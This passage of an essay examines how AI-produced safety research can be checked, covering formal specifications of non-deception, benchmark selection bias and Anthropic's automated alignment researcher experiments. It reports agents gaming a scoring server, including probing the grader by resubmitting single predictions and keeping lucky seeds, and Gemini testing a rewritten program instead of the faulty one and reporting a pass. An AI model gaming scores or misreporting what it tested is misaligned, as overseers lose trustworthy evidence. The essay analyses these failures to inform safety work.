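The essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* criticizes the related idea that formal proofs can make AI-written software trustworthy. It describes asking an early version of Gemini to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported a pass. An AI system asked to verify complicated software could similarly prove something about a simplified copy instead.

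Another question in the essay is how much of the surrounding system a proof should cover. A proof about a nuclear reactor's controller might cover only the program, or also the compiler, the chip and the reactor's temperature. Each addition makes the guarantee more relevant but lengthens the specification that people have to review. Nobody fully knows how some layers behave. RowHammer attacks, for example, exploit physical effects in memory chips that a simplified description of the chip leaves out.

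A commenter replied that people could write the software in Lean from the start, leaving no separate copy to compare. One of the essay's authors agreed that this would simplify things greatly but expected most AI-assisted programming to stay in Python and TypeScript. Writing in Lean also wouldn't help with the reactor's temperature. The authors still think verified software is worth pursuing, and that helping people work out and test their specifications is one of the main ways forward.

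### "This system will not deceive its users"

Another objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the most important specifications are too hard to write. The Riemann hypothesis takes a line or two in Lean, and experts agree that those lines are right. No comparable statement exists for the claim that an AI system will not deceive its users. Here are some attempts, still in English:

| Draft | Deception it allows | Acceptable behaviour it forbids | What someone would have to define |
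|---|---|---|---|
| The system never makes a false statement | Misleading people with true statements | Honest mistakes; fiction | Whether any given sentence is true |
| It never states what it believes to be false | Misleading people with true statements | Fiction | What a neural network believes |
| It never causes a user to believe something false | Attempts that fail | Clear answers that a user misreads | What each user will conclude |
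| It never tries to make a user believe what it believes to be false | Little, if any | Bluffing in a card game the user asked to play | What a neural network believes and intends |

The last draft is probably closest to what people mean, but also the hardest to formalize. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world. Requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful avoids this problem, but requires a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about whether some borderline cases count as harm.

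A system that never outputs anything satisfies all four drafts. People would therefore need to specify usefulness as well as honesty.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal account of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. They also expect AI to help, for instance by finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict. This could be very useful, because a reviewer who would never have thought of card games may have a clear opinion once somebody mentions them. But it only helps people find out what they want, and doesn't settle disagreements between people who want different things.

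*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers rely on indirect measures of safety because nobody can safely put a powerful AI system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers instead test its honesty in artificial situations, examine its internal workings or experiment on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones that lack clear criteria for success. They are most concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

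### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Alignment Researchers*, which describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to raise a score on an alignment problem. The researchers wrote that they deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are much less neat.

The problem was to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future AI system more capable than the people supervising it. The score is the fraction of the performance gap between the two models that the training recovers. Suppose the weak model answers 60% of test questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on the correct answers. If it reaches 75% by learning from the weak model, it recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points, a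 score of 0.75.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues set a human baseline in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of them spent seven days tuning four known methods on the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. They devised methods, trained models and shared their findings. A separate server held the correct answers and scored the agents' predictions, which reached 0.97.

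The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging computer code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on code. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method in that trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial didn't test the method that had scored 0.97.

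The agents also found exploits:

- On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct.
- On the coding task, they ran the code to see whether it worked.
- They also worked out which AI model had written each piece of code, and which models' code was more often correct.
- They trained with many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built on it.
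- They changed one prediction at a time and resubmitted. If the score went up, the new answer was correct.

None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, about ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the exploits.

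In the first three exploits, the predictions were accurate, but the evaluator did not require the strong model to learn from the weak one, which was the purpose of the research. Some of the shortcuts also worked on the harder test questions, which were included to catch methods that work only on familiar data.

Even without exploits, a high score leaves a large question open, because the researchers needed the correct answers to calculate it. People would not have those answers for an AI system whose work they cannot judge, so they could not calculate the score in the situation it is meant to represent.

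A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), made cheating harder. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. The agents never saw the test questions, one benchmark for each behaviour stayed hidden from them, and another model inspected their code before each run. Models trained with the agents' top methods did better than the untrained models on all ten hidden benchmarks. A later review, which may have missed some cheating, flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly for rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

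One of the ten behaviours was deception, which Chen and colleagues defined as stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false. This definition resembles the second draft in the table above. On the benchmarks the agents could optimize, the best method closed 82% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. This is a real improvement, but a model that never deceived anyone by Chen and colleagues' definition could still mislead people with true statements.

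Chen and colleagues consider this kind of research comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgement, is used to test whether a method works. They acknowledge that benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. People still have to choose the benchmarks and interpret the scores, and those are the fuzzy judgements that concern Bowkis and colleagues.

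### What carries over from mathematics

Some AI-produced safety research consists of theorems and is as easy to check as other theorems. An AI system might prove that a training algorithm has some property, or that a program restricting another AI system meets its specification. People can treat these results like any other formal proof, provided they also examine the assumptions about the environment.

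A demonstrated failure can also serve as a certificate. If an AI system finds a prompt that makes a model lie, anyone with access to the model can run the prompt and read the reply. But no such certificate exists for the claim that a model will never lie, just as finding a set of eight numbers does not show that no set of nine exists. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT's model for months, but users still found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

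Publishing a specification before the search starts helps in both fields. The agents in the follow-up had to write a description of each method before they saw its score, and could not change it afterwards to suit the result.

However, the principle that a result is equally good whoever supplies it does not extend to benchmark scores. A proof is valid however many attempts failed before it, but a noisy score is weaker evidence if it is the best of many. If 150 equally good methods receive scores with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chen and colleagues note that this kind of bias inflates their agents' best scores, each of which came from roughly 150 attempts. So a reader needs to know how the agents produced a score, including how many times they tried.

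Proofs are also easier to combine than evidence about safety. If the kernel accepts ten lemmas and a proof that uses them all, the final theorem is as certain as the lemmas. Suppose instead that ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing that a model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If there is also a 5% chance that the studies share a false assumption that would make them all miss the scheming, the chance is about 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be a particular problem when copies of one AI model do the research, because the copies have the same training and blind spots.

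| AI-produced result | What a check can establish | Does it matter who produced it, and how? | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof about an algorithm | The formal statement is true | No | Whether the statement and its assumptions fit the real system |
| A prompt that makes a model lie | The model gives that reply | No | Whether the reply counts as a lie |
| A training method with a high score | The trained model gets that score | Yes, because of repeated attempts and exploits | Whether the benchmark represents real use |
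| An overall assessment that a model is safe | The cited experiments give the reported results | Yes, because the experiments may share errors | Whether the evidence is sufficient |

Human review of the last two kinds has its own weakness. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if developers train AI systems to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice. This is the same selection effect that produces exploits, except that the evaluators are human reviewers. It could happen even if the AI system is not scheming.

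Mistakes in mathematical specifications also usually do little harm. The loophole in the official Navier–Stokes problem, for example, hurt nobody. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that if a safety assessment is too optimistic, a developer may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.
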